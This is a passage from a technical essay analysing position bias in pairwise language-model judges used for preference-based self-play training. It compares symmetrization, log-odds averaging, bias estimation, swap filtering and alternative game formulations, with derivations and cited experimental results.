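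The "1 −" in the formula is easy to omit. A program that omits it averages J(y, y') and J(y', y) and gets 1/2 + S, which keeps the bias and discards the preference.

### One query in random order

Symmetrization doesn't require a second query. If a program tosses a fair coin before each comparison to decide which answer comes first, y wins with probability

½ J(y, y') + ½ [1 − J(y', y)] = Q(y, y')

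The expected game is therefore the same as with averaging.

The pairwise judges in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, shuffle the two answers by default, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Developers who write their own judge must implement the shuffling themselves. The documentation's example of a custom judge compares the lengths of two answers without shuffling them. It picks the second answer when the lengths are equal, so the second of two identical answers always wins.

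The program must choose the order at random for every query. If it draws one order per pair and keeps it throughout training, the payoff for that pair stays at J(a, b) or 1 − J(b, a). For two equally good answers with D = 0.2, one answer then scores 0.6 and the other 0.4, depending only on the order drawn. At τ = 0.008, the higher-scoring answer becomes exp(0.1/0.008) ≈ 270,000 times as likely as the other.

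Shuffling also doesn't fix the scoring of ties. If the program only records whether the policy's answer won, a tie counts as a loss in either position. The formula for Q avoids this because the scores for y and y' always sum to one, so a tie counts as half a win for each.

### Variance and the number of queries

Two queries about the same pair give a more precise estimate if they cover both orders. Let p₁ be the probability that y wins when it comes first and p₂ the probability that it wins when it comes second, and let p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2. The average of two verdicts has variance

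- p̄(1 − p̄)/2 if the program shuffles each query independently
- [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/4 if it queries each order once

The second variance is smaller by (p₁ − p₂)²/8, which equals D²/8 because p₁ − p₂ = D(y, y'). For two equally good answers, this reduction is a fraction D² of the first variance: 4% at D = 0.2, 25% at 0.5, and 61% at 0.78, the average gap that Brocai and Becker's figures imply for Gemma-3-4B on reading passages.

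Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the order of the score options in a rubric. With ten judgments per text, 10 of 12 tests showed no detectable difference between perfectly balanced and random orders in agreement with human ratings. Judges that benefited from varying the order got about two-thirds of the improvement from the first three orderings.

The cost of querying both orders grows quickly with the number of answers:

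| Answers | Every pair once, in random order | Every pair in both orders | Each answer against two neighbours in a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 16 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 100 |

Self-play needs an answer's average win rate against the current policy, not its exact win rate against each opponent, so a second query may be more useful on a new opponent. Let V be the variance of Q(y, y') across opponents y'. Comparing y with one opponent in both orders gives a more precise estimate than comparing it with two opponents, each in random order, only if the average of D² exceeds 4V. If D is 0.2 for every pair, using a second opponent is better when the standard deviation of Q(y, y') across opponents is above 0.1.

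A better design compares y with two opponents, placing y first against one and second against the other. Querying one opponent in both orders beats this only if the variance of D across opponents exceeds 4V. A constant order bias, however large, adds nothing to that variance, so it gives no reason to repeat a pair.

NVIDIA used the circle in the table to train Nemotron 3 Nano, an open language model. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt. A *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them, then compares each answer with the next and the last with the first, so each answer comes first once and second once. Any single comparison may still favour a position, but the bias averages out because the answers come from the same model and their arrangement in the circle is arbitrary.

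But balancing positions doesn't make NVIDIA's reward antisymmetric. The reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and an answer's basic reward is the average of its two scores. Both answers in a comparison can score 5, or both can score 1. If an answer's score didn't depend on its opponent, this gap would be separable, and so harmless for convergence, and the "hidden reward" would be the helpfulness that NVIDIA wants to increase.

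### Averaging weakens some preferences more than others

Symmetrization makes the judge's two preferences sum to one, but K may still differ from the preference the judge would report without order bias, as the earlier example with short and long answers showed.

Even a bonus that is the same for all answers can distort K if it acts on the log-odds. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, compare the averaged probability with the one that the judge would give without the bonus. With honest margin d and bonus b, averaging gives

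Q = [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]/2

They prove that Q is closer to 1/2 than σ(d) whenever b and d are not zero, though always on the same side of it. For b = 2:

| Honest margin d | Win probability without bias | After averaging both orders | Share of the margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 44% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 48% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 63% |
| 4 | 98% | 94% | 91% |

At d = 1 the preference loses about half its strength, as if τ had doubled for that pair. A developer can't undo this by halving τ, because clear preferences lose much less of their strength than weak ones.

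Claude-Haiku-4.5 had an estimated bonus of 4.7 in favour of the second answer on news summaries. With a bonus that large, averaging the two orders turns a 73% preference into 51%. If τ = 0.008 and the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the trained model then gives the better answer only 79% of the time, instead of almost always.

This loss has a simple upper limit on what can survive. Because p₁ and p₂ both lie between 0 and 1 and differ by D,

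|Q − 1/2| ≤ (1 − |D|)/2

If a judge has D = 0.8 on some pair, its symmetrized preference can't be stronger than 60 to 40, however much better one answer is.

A judge that always returns its more likely verdict loses even more. With b = 2 and d = 1, it picks whichever answer is shown first, so Q is exactly 1/2 and training receives no information about the pair. Some randomness in the verdicts would help, because their average would then lean towards the better answer.

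Under this model, averaging weakens preferences but keeps the direction of each one, so an answer that beats all others remains the equilibrium if there is no KL penalty. If the preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium can move.

Suppose answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 0.7 before any order bias, so every margin K is 0.2. The equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the judge then has an order bias of about 1.9 in log-odds when it compares answers 1 and 2, and none on the other pairs. Averaging the two orders halves the margin between answers 1 and 2 to 0.1. The equilibrium becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), as in the earlier cycle where random errors halved one margin.

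Training converges to this policy, which wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival under the averaged judge. But under the honest preferences, answer 1 beats it 54% of the time.

Even a bonus that is the same for every pair can cause such a shift. Suppose the log-odds margin is 1 for the pair of answers 1 and 2, and 3 for each of the other two pairs. A uniform bonus of 2 then lowers the share of answer 3 from 20% to 13%.

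### Averaging log-odds

An alternative is to average on the log-odds scale. Writing logit(p) for log[p/(1 − p)], the combined margin is

[logit J(y, y') + logit(1 − J(y', y))]/2

When the bonus is additive, the two terms are d + b and d − b, so their average is d. For b = 2 and d = 1, the terms are 3 and −1, which average to 1 and give the same 73% preference as a judge with no bonus. Swapping the answers flips the sign of the average, so the oracle is antisymmetric even if the bonus is not additive.

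This method needs the judge's probabilities, which a single verdict doesn't provide. A developer could estimate them from repeated queries, but if all the votes in one order agree, the estimated log-odds are infinite. An error of 0.01 in a probability also changes the log-odds more near the extremes, by about 0.2 near 0.95 compared with 0.04 near 0.5. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probability it attaches to its final verdict also depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

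Also, the correction is exact only if the bonus is additive in log-odds. Suppose a judge instead adds 10 percentage points to the first answer's win probability, and answer a should beat answer b 70% of the time. Answer a wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct 70%, while averaging the log-odds gives 71%.

### Estimating the bias with DIAL

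A third option is to estimate the bonus from many comparisons and subtract it. In DIAL, each judge k has a score for every item and one order effect b_k. The log-odds that it prefers item i to item j are

- s(i) − s(j) + b_k when i comes first
- s(i) − s(j) − b_k when i comes second

DIAL fits the scores and order effects together by maximum likelihood, then uses only the scores. It doesn't need every pair to be judged in both orders. Cai and colleagues prove that the order effect can be separated from the scores exactly when the comparisons connect all the items and contain a cycle in which the order effects don't cancel.

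Suppose a judge adds a nonzero bias b to the log-odds of whichever answer it sees first. If it compares A with B, B with C and C with A, seeing the first-named answer first each time, the scores cancel when the three log-odds are added, leaving 3b. Reversing the display order of one or more pairs changes the total to b, −b or −3b, but never to zero. Three answers are therefore enough to make the judge's preferences inconsistent with any set of scores.

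A design that always shows the new model's answer before the old model's fails this test. Every cycle then alternates between new and old answers, so the order effects cancel, and a preference for the first position is indistinguishable from higher quality in the new model.

The shortcut is risky for NLHF because it assumes that scores explain all preferences. Suppose the judge has no order bias, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a log-odds margin of 1. The log-odds from the same three queries add up to 3, so the cycle is fitted as an order effect of 1, and the three answers get equal scores. Showing the same pair in both orders, as *BayesJudge* does, avoids this because the estimate of b then doesn't depend on a ranking.

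Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language-model judges, covering three sets of human preference data. In one test they used five order-sensitive judges and swapped only 5% of the comparisons, so nearly all showed the answers in the same order. A model that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human preferences. The versions of DIAL that account for order remained stable, even with eight added artificial judges that responded only to position.

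These experiments gave one score to each of 5 to 20 language models, whereas self-play would need scores for individual answers. Removing order effects also doesn't make a judge agree with people, so DIAL uses a small number of human comparisons to correct the scores further.

### Accepting only verdicts that survive the swap

Some tools query the judge in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. AG2, an open-source framework for building AI agents, does this in its pairwise evaluation tool and describes it as cancelling position bias. For a preference game, the result depends on how split verdicts are handled.

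If the earlier judge, with J(a, b) = 0.7 and J(b, a) = 0.5, answers the two queries independently, answer a wins both times with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, answer b wins both times with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the two verdicts disagree with probability 0.5.

| A split verdict counts as | P(a, b) | P(b, a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| half a win for each | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| nothing for either | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
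| no comparison (dropped) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

Half-wins give the same payoff as symmetrization for any judge without ties, since the average of two opposite verdicts is 1/2.

Scoring split verdicts as zero breaks the identity even if the judge has no order bias. A judge that tosses a fair coin between two copies of an answer picks the policy's copy in both orders only 25% of the time, so D is −0.5. For a pair with a clear winner, D is close to zero. The filter therefore in effect scores ties as losses.

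Dropping split verdicts ensures that the two preference probabilities for each pair still add up to one, but it exaggerates the preference. Among the remaining verdicts, the odds in favour of a are the product of its odds in the two orders, so an additive log-odds bonus b for position cancels and the true margin doubles from d to 2d. With b = 2 and d = 1, the remaining verdicts favour the better answer 88% of the time, compared with 73% without the bonus and 61% with averaging. Filtering also discards 71% of the query pairs in this case.

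In self-play, dropping verdicts changes the distribution of opponents as well. Opponents close to y in quality produce more split verdicts, so y's score mostly reflects opponents about which the judge is decisive. If h is y's score with half-wins and A is the share of its comparisons that survive, its score among the surviving comparisons is

1/2 + (h − 1/2)/A

An answer with h = 0.55 and A = 0.9 scores 0.556, while one with h = 0.53 and A = 0.3 scores 0.6. The second answer scores higher despite its lower h only because the judge contradicts itself more often about it.

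Without a KL penalty, this doesn't change the equilibrium, because every answer the equilibrium policy uses has h = 1/2. With a penalty, it has the same effect as a smaller τ for answers with low agreement.

### What training pipelines do

Several recent pipelines balance the orders in one of these ways, though few published experiments isolate the benefit. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. Its judge reads two attempts at a task in both orders, scoring each attempt both times, and the pipeline adds each attempt's two scores. An attempt's round-robin result is the share of opponents with a lower total, so neither attempt gets credit when their totals are equal. This brings back the kind of gap that arises when ties count as losses, although the pipeline trains on the attempts' ranks rather than their win rates.

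ArenaRL saves queries with a knockout tournament seeded by a preliminary round. With eight attempts per task, it compares 14 pairs instead of the 28 in a round-robin. On travel planning, agents trained with the knockout beat the baseline answers 32.5% of the time, and those trained with the round-robin 32.9%. Both formats query each pair in both orders, so the knockout takes 28 judge calls, as many as a round-robin in a single order. The comparison doesn't show whether the knockout or the single-order round-robin would train the better agent.

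Other pipelines try to reduce the bias in the judge itself. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) puts both orders of each pair in the same training batch and adds a squared penalty when the reward model's judgments are inconsistent. NVIDIA also trains its generative reward model on both orders. A model trained this way may need only one query per pair instead of two, but a penalty or extra data only reduces the inconsistency between orders.

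*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that its pairwise reward model at first favoured the second response, and that reinforcement learning gradually brought the share of verdicts for the first response to about 50%. The share kept varying between batches until the developers weighted training to counteract position bias. A share of 50% shows that the average of D is zero, but the gap can still be large for individual pairs.

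Averaging the two orders doesn't fix a judge that responds mostly to position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several judges with responses in the original, reversed and random order. On a test of instruction following, one judge, RRM-7B, was 75.8% accurate in one order and 29.6% in another. The midpoint is 52.7%, so after averaging this judge would be little better than chance. The paper's own judge was much more stable, and its training pipeline randomizes the order when it collects rewards.

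A difference in accuracy can also miss the bias entirely. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which evaluates judges of generated images, uses accuracy in the original order minus accuracy in the reversed order as its main measure of positional instability. If the better image comes first in a share f of the original pairs, and the average gap is the same for those pairs as for the rest, the expected difference is

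(2f − 1) × average D

On a test set with f = 1/2, a judge that always picks the first image scores 50% in both orders, so it appears perfectly stable.

*LCES* (2025) compares automated essay scoring with and without a correction for position bias, measuring agreement with human grades, where 1 is perfect. On one collection of essays, the correction raised agreement from 0.510 to 0.536 for Mistral-7B, whose verdict changed on 51.4% of pairs when the order was reversed. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement fell slightly, from 0.664 to 0.658. Judges that were already fairly consistent generally gained little.

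This evidence comes from scoring fixed texts. Self-play can be more sensitive to any remaining bias, because the model changes its answers in response, and the KL penalty may do little to restrain those changes. NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)* guide for the larger Nemotron 3 Super, which also relies mainly on pairwise comparisons, sets the KL penalty to 0.0001. That is one-eightieth of the τ used by Munos and colleagues, though NVIDIA's rewards are on a different scale.

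### What an averaged verdict hides

A symmetrized preference of 1/2 may come from a judge that finds two answers equally good, or from one that always picks the answer shown first but would prefer one of them if it had no order bias. There is nothing to learn from the pair in the first case, but a better judge could provide a useful signal in the second.

Disagreement between the two orders also indicates how reliable a judge is. Feng and colleagues compared their inconsistency measure for 13 judges with the judges' results on two benchmarks with known correct answers. The rank correlation was 0.80 with LLMBar, whose adversarial questions include a wrong answer designed to look appealing, and 0.89 with RewardBench 2. Calculating the measure requires a separate verdict for each order.

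Even separate verdicts reflect both order effects and random variation between queries. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues) therefore measures repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness separately. Averaging all the verdicts on a pair merges these into one number.

A developer can keep part of this information without running extra comparisons by recording which position won each shuffled comparison. If the judge can't declare ties, the average gap is twice the amount by which the first position's share of wins exceeds 1/2. With 10,000 independent verdicts, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.01.

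Sorting the same records by a feature of the first-shown answer, such as its length, can reveal a bonus that depends on the answer.

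## Keeping the asymmetric judge and solving a different game

Symmetrization removes the part of a judge's preference that depends on position. A developer can instead keep the judge's probabilities and choose a game that doesn't require them to sum to one. The calculations below are again short derivations unless a source is named.

### One policy for each position

The simplest option is to give player 2 a payoff of 1 − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) and train a separate policy for each player. π₁ writes the answers shown to the judge first, and π₂ writes the answers shown second. The minimax theorem holds for any matrix P, so for some value v, π₁ can guarantee a win rate of v and π₂ can guarantee 1 − v. But v can now lie anywhere within max|D|/2 of 1/2.

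The harder question is which policy to deploy, since a user sees only one answer, which has no position. In the earlier two-answer oracle, answer 1 wins with probability 0.60 against answer 1 and 0.20 against answer 2, and answer 2 wins with probability 0.55 against answer 1 and 0.60 against answer 2. At equilibrium, π₁ gives answer 2 with probability 8/9, and π₂ gives answer 1 with the same probability. But when the order is random, answer 2 wins 67.5% of its comparisons with answer 1. A developer who deployed π₂ would mostly serve the answer that the judge likes less on average, because that answer is harder to beat from the second position.

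Game theorists have a standard way to make such a game symmetric. Each player prepares a policy for each role, and a fair coin decides who plays which role. *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria* (Stein, 2010) credits this construction to von Neumann. Gale, Kuhn and Tucker published a symmetrization method for zero-sum games in 1950, and *A symmetrization for finite two-person games* (Jurg, Jansen and Potters, 1992) extended it to games that are not zero-sum.

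If one player prepares (π₁, π₂) and the other (ρ₁, ρ₂), the first player's win probability is

½ P(π₁ ≻ ρ₂) + ½ [1 − P(ρ₁ ≻ π₂)]

For any P, the payoffs before and after swapping the players sum to 1, so the enlarged game is antisymmetric and self-play works again. One network can represent both policies if its prompt states the role. The payoff is a sum of one term per role, so the exponential update treats the roles separately. Nash-MD's convergence theorem applies to the pair of policies. Each role counts for only half the payoff, so the developer must halve τ to keep the same balance between winning and staying near the reference policy. Halving τ makes the theorem's bound four times as large.

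Now suppose that the policy can't see its role, so that π₁ = π₂ = π and ρ₁ = ρ₂ = ρ. The payoff becomes

½ P(π ≻ ρ) + ½ [1 − P(ρ ≻ π)] = Q(π ≻ ρ)

which is symmetrization, or equivalently judging in random order. The only thing that two-role training adds is the ability to write differently for each position.

*On Skew-Symmetric Games* (Hao and Cheng, 2017) gives a decomposition that shows what that ability is worth. It proves that any two-player game with the same options for both players is the sum of a symmetric game and a game in which swapping the roles reverses the sign of every payoff. For the game with payoffs P and 1 − P, the symmetric game has payoff matrix K (leaving out the constant 1/2), and the other has payoff matrix S. S is the advantage of playing first for each pair, and it cancels when the roles are hidden.

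A policy that can't see its role can lose to one that can. In the two-answer example, the role-blind equilibrium always gives answer 2. An opponent that gives answer 2 when its answer is shown first and answer 1 when its answer is shown second beats the role-blind policy 52.5% of the time. That opponent has only learned to exploit the judge's order bias, so a developer who cares about users has little reason to want that advantage.

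### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, make the two roles useful in their own right. A *leader* π answers the prompt. A *follower* ω then reads the prompt and the leader's answer y, and writes a reply y' that should beat it. The objective of Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF) is

max over π of min over ω of E[ P(y, y') + τ_F KL(ω, ω_ref) ] − τ_L KL(π, μ)

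where ω_ref is the follower's reference policy, and τ_F and τ_L are the KL strengths of the two players. In most Stackelberg games the follower knows only the leader's policy. Here it sees the actual answer, so the leader gains nothing by randomising, and without KL penalties there is always a solution in which neither player randomises.

Pásztor and colleagues prove that the regularized problem has a unique solution for any preference function, provided that both KL strengths are positive and the reference policies give every answer some probability. The proof works backwards. For a given y, the follower's best reply is

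ω⋆(y' | y) ∝ ω_ref(y' | y) · exp[−P(y, y')/τ_F]

This doesn't depend on the leader's policy, so each answer the leader might give has a fixed score, and the leader's problem is ordinary RLHF with those scores as rewards. No step compares P(y, y') with P(y', y), so the result holds for any antisymmetry gap.

The formula printed in the proof does use antisymmetry. It replaces exp[−P(y, y')/τ_F] with exp[P(y', y)/τ_F], which multiplies each reply's weight by exp[D(y, y')/τ_F], up to a constant factor. At 0.001, the KL strength that worked best in the paper's experiments, a difference of 0.01 in D between two replies would change their relative probability by a factor of 22,000. This error doesn't affect training, because the StackelbergGDA algorithm queries P(y, y') once per pair and uses the result for both players with opposite signs.

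A unique solution can still be a poor one. If ties count as losses for the leader, then P(y, y) = 0, and without a KL penalty the follower's best reply to any answer is to copy it. Every answer then scores zero, so the scores give the leader no reason to prefer one answer to another. Counting ties as wins for the leader avoids this, because a follower that copies always loses.

The main experiments used the second rule. Pásztor and colleagues trained five score models, one for each attribute such as correctness or verbosity, on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 rated dialogues. They set P(y, y') to the share of these models that scored y at least as high as y'. An answer therefore beats a copy of itself with probability 1, so D = 1. Distinct long answers rarely get equal scores, so the gap is probably close to zero elsewhere. In self-play, the same rule would make any single canned reply an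 equilibrium. Such a collapse is plausible with this oracle, since the RLHF baseline, which isn't a self-play method, collapsed to one refusal to discuss politics.

Order bias could mislead the follower in a different way. With the two-answer oracle, the leader gives answer 2, whose worst result is 55%, instead of answer 1, whose worst result is 20%. The follower then replaces answer 2 with answer 1, although the judge prefers answer 2 when the order is random.

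Even a perfect judge doesn't restore the 50% guarantee. In the Condorcet example, the follower always picks the answer that beats the leader's, so the leader wins only a third of the time. In return, the developer gets a model that can revise its answers. If a user with one of the three rankings keeps asking for another answer, three independent draws from the Nash equilibrium include the user's favourite 70% of the time. A leader's answer and two revisions always include it, because together they cover the whole cycle.

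In a test on 20 answers per prompt, preferences formed a cycle for 57% of prompts. Pásztor and colleagues compared SLHF with a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD, starting from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes:

| Model size | Leader's win rate against Nash-MD | Follower's win rate against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% |

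SLHF has an advantage at the smallest model size, but its follower needs two generations to produce an answer where Nash-MD needs one, and the advantage is gone at the largest size. The leader was still improving when training of the largest model stopped. SLHF's ability to revise answers is more distinctive. The smallest follower's revisions of Nash-MD's answers beat the originals 60.0% of the time, whereas the Nash-MD model's revisions of its own answers won only 49.3%.

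A larger run started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and used a 70-billion-parameter judge. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. But on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the follower scored 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5%. StackelbergGDA's convergence guarantee covers only the average policy, and Pásztor and colleagues leave a guarantee for the last policy as an open problem.

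### Accepting a general-sum game

A developer can also use each player's own win probability as its payoff and accept that the payoffs no longer have a constant sum. No-regret learning still reaches a solution, but a weaker one than a Nash equilibrium.

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution over pairs of answers such that neither player would gain, on average, by committing to one fixed answer before the pair is drawn. For player 1 this means

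E[P(y, y')] ≥ E[P(z, y')] for every answer z

and player 2 has a matching condition. Self-play produces such a distribution if one picks a training round at random and draws both answers from that round's policy. The condition then holds up to an error of Reg(T)/T, the average regret, which goes to zero.

In a constant-sum game, the players' average policies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. With an antisymmetry gap, they may not. In the two-answer example, suppose the players always give the same answer as each other, answer 1 half the time and answer 2 the other half. Each player wins 60% of the time. A player who always gave answer 1 instead would win 40%, and one who always gave answer 2 would win 57.5%, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a deployed model has no partner to coordinate with. Its average policy gives each answer half the time and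 wins 48.75% against an independent copy. A player could raise that to 57.5% by always giving answer 2, so the average policies are not a Nash equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors with a log-odds bonus of 1 for the policy's answer, two copies of the policy that always give the same randomly chosen answer each win 73% of the time. Copies that choose independently and mix evenly each win 65%. The extra wins would look like improvement on a training curve, although the answers are no better.

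Because both answers in a round come from the same policy, self-play can't produce every kind of correlation. Stein calls a correlated equilibrium *exchangeable* if it is a mixture of cases in which both players draw independently from the same policy. A correlated equilibrium is stricter than a coarse one because players must not want to deviate even after they learn their own answer. Self-play would reach an exchangeable equilibrium if the learner met a similarly stricter regret condition. Stein shows that such an equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at most as a power of the game's size. The error alluded to in the paper's title concerns a later step. However, some exchangeable equilibria are neither symmetric Nash equilibria nor mixtures of them, so the deployed policy may still not be a best reply to itself.

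Finding an exact Nash equilibrium is much harder. For general two-player games, the problem is *PPAD-complete*. A solution always exists, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known, and such an algorithm would also give one for every other problem in the class PPAD. Symmetry doesn't help, because any two-player game has an equivalent symmetric game whose symmetric equilibria yield equilibria of the original (Griesmer, Hoffman and Robinson, *On Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, 1963). A fast method for symmetric games would therefore solve all two-player games. Any symmetric game can also be rescaled so that its payoffs lie between 0 and 1, which makes it the preference game of some conceivable judge.

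Two separate learners may also end at a non-symmetric equilibrium, in which they play different strategies. *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria* (2014) constructs, from any two-player game, a symmetric game whose non-symmetric equilibria correspond to pairs of distinct equilibria of the original. Deciding whether a symmetric game has a non-symmetric equilibrium is therefore NP-hard, because deciding whether a general two-player game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard.

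These are worst-case results, and they matter less when the gap is small. If both players use the symmetrized game's equilibrium strategy in the original game, neither can gain more than max|D| by switching. Symmetrization therefore gives an approximate equilibrium of the general-sum game with no extra computation, and the hardness matters only to a developer who wants a closer approximation than max|D|.

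The structure of D can also make the problem easy. Two-player games are known to be tractable if their payoff matrices add up to a matrix of rank one, where each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. In a preference game the payoffs add up to 1 + D, and the separable part of D acts only as a reward for each answer, so only the rank of the rest of D matters.

Suppose that this remainder is c(y)c(y'). For example, c might be +0.3 for formal answers and −0.3 for informal ones if the judge tends to favour the first answer when the styles match and the second when they differ. An answer's bonus is then c(y)/2 times the average of c under the opponent's policy. If we guess this average, the bonus becomes a fixed reward for y, and the rest is an antisymmetric game that linear programming can solve. The guess is right if the solution has the same average. We can therefore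 find a symmetric equilibrium by searching over one number, repeatedly halving the interval. The same method works for a remainder of −c(y)c(y').

Any gap between two answers has this form, but extra ties between exact copies don't. With n answers, a gap confined to copies leaves a remainder of rank n − 1. But if those ties count as losses, the game is stable and self-play with a KL penalty still converges. Rank alone therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a judge will cause problems. For language models, even a guarantee polynomial in n is of little use, because the number of possible answers is enormous.

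### Players who care about bad outcomes

The constant sum can also fail when the judge is antisymmetric. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average win probability in NLHF with a *risk measure* R, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. R can be conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst quarter. It can also be entropic risk, which gives outcomes exponentially more weight as they get worse.

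Suppose an answer always beats half of its opponents and always loses to the other half. Player 1's worst quarter of outcomes is all losses, so its CVaR is 0. Player 2 also loses half the time, so its CVaR is 0 too. The two CVaRs add up to 0, while the average win rates add up to 1.

The remedy is *translation invariance*: adding a constant c to every outcome adds c to R. Let Y' be an answer drawn from the opponent's policy. Horwitz and colleagues score player 1's answer a by R[P(a, Y')] and player 2's by R[−P(Y', a)]. Then

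R[−P(Y', a)] = R[P(a, Y') − 1] = R[P(a, Y')] − 1

Both players therefore rank the answers in the same way against the same opponent. The game has a unique equilibrium for any positive KL strength, it is symmetric, and training a single policy is enough to look for it. (As printed, the definition of a risk measure can't be satisfied. It requires R to fall when outcomes improve, yet to rise by c when every outcome improves by c. The argument above needs only the second property.)

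The first equality in that line is antisymmetry. With a gap, it becomes

R[−P(Y', a)] = R[P(a, Y') − 1 − D(a, Y')]

and D(a, Y') varies with the opponent's answer, so translation invariance can't take it outside R. Consider an opponent that always gives y'. The two players' scores for a then differ by 1 + D(a, y'), and they rank answers in the same way for certain only if this is the same for every a. Since D(a, y') = D(y', a), that requires D to be constant. Horwitz and colleagues say that a developer must keep two policies when the conditions of their theorem fail, which leads back to one policy per role.

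Alternatively, both players could receive R[P(a, Y')], which makes the game symmetric by definition. Separable gaps are then no longer harmless for convergence, because under a nonlinear R, the part that depends only on the opponent's answer changes which opponents count as bad outcomes, and so can change the best reply.

Horwitz and colleagues' convergence condition compares the KL strength τ with a measure of how strongly R distorts the game. Let J_R be the matrix of derivatives of the answers' scores with respect to the opponent's probabilities, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue, over all policies, of (J_R + J_Rᵀ)/2 restricted to differences between policies. If λ is below τ/2, extragradient, the two-step method behind EGPO, converges to the equilibrium at a rate of (1 − ημ_R)^T after T rounds, where μ_R = τ − 2λ. A risk measure that makes λ negative speeds up convergence.

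If R is the plain average, J_R is simply P, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of S on differences. An antisymmetry gap and a risk measure therefore enter the condition through the same quantity, and their effects may add up or offset each other. At τ = 0.008, λ must be below 0.004. With no risk adjustment, an oracle that is antisymmetric except that it picks the first of two identical answers more than 50.4% of the time already exceeds this. (Pinsker's inequality shows that a unique symmetric equilibrium needs only λ < 2τ.)

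The experiments test safety training, not robustness to an inconsistent judge. Horwitz and colleagues trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and harm. A model won a comparison only if a language-model judge preferred its answer and a separate model rated it safer. The table shows the average win rate on the worst 12.5% of 100 prompts, for the same algorithm with and without entropic risk:

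| Prompts | Without risk adjustment | With entropic risk (level 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1% | 37.1% |
| Helpfulness and safety conflict | 33.8% | 40.3% |
| Most severe harms | 57.2% | 60.9% |
| Low-severity harms | 50.8% | 53.6% |

The reported uncertainties are about 5 to 12 points, so the intervals overlap in every row. This variant was also the best of the five risk-adjusted ones. On the worst quarter of prompts, 7 of the 20 combinations of variant and prompt set did worse than the same baseline. Horwitz and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but these results support that only for the strongest variant.

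A developer with an order-biased judge can still use the method by symmetrizing P first, as long as they average over the two orders before applying R. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge picks whichever is shown first 60% of the time. Averaging gives a win probability of 0.5. If R instead treats the random order as one more source of uncertainty, the outcomes are 0.6 and 0.4, and CVaR over the worst half is 0.4. The game is still antisymmetric in the sense the method needs, but it penalises answers on which the judge's verdict depends strongly on position.
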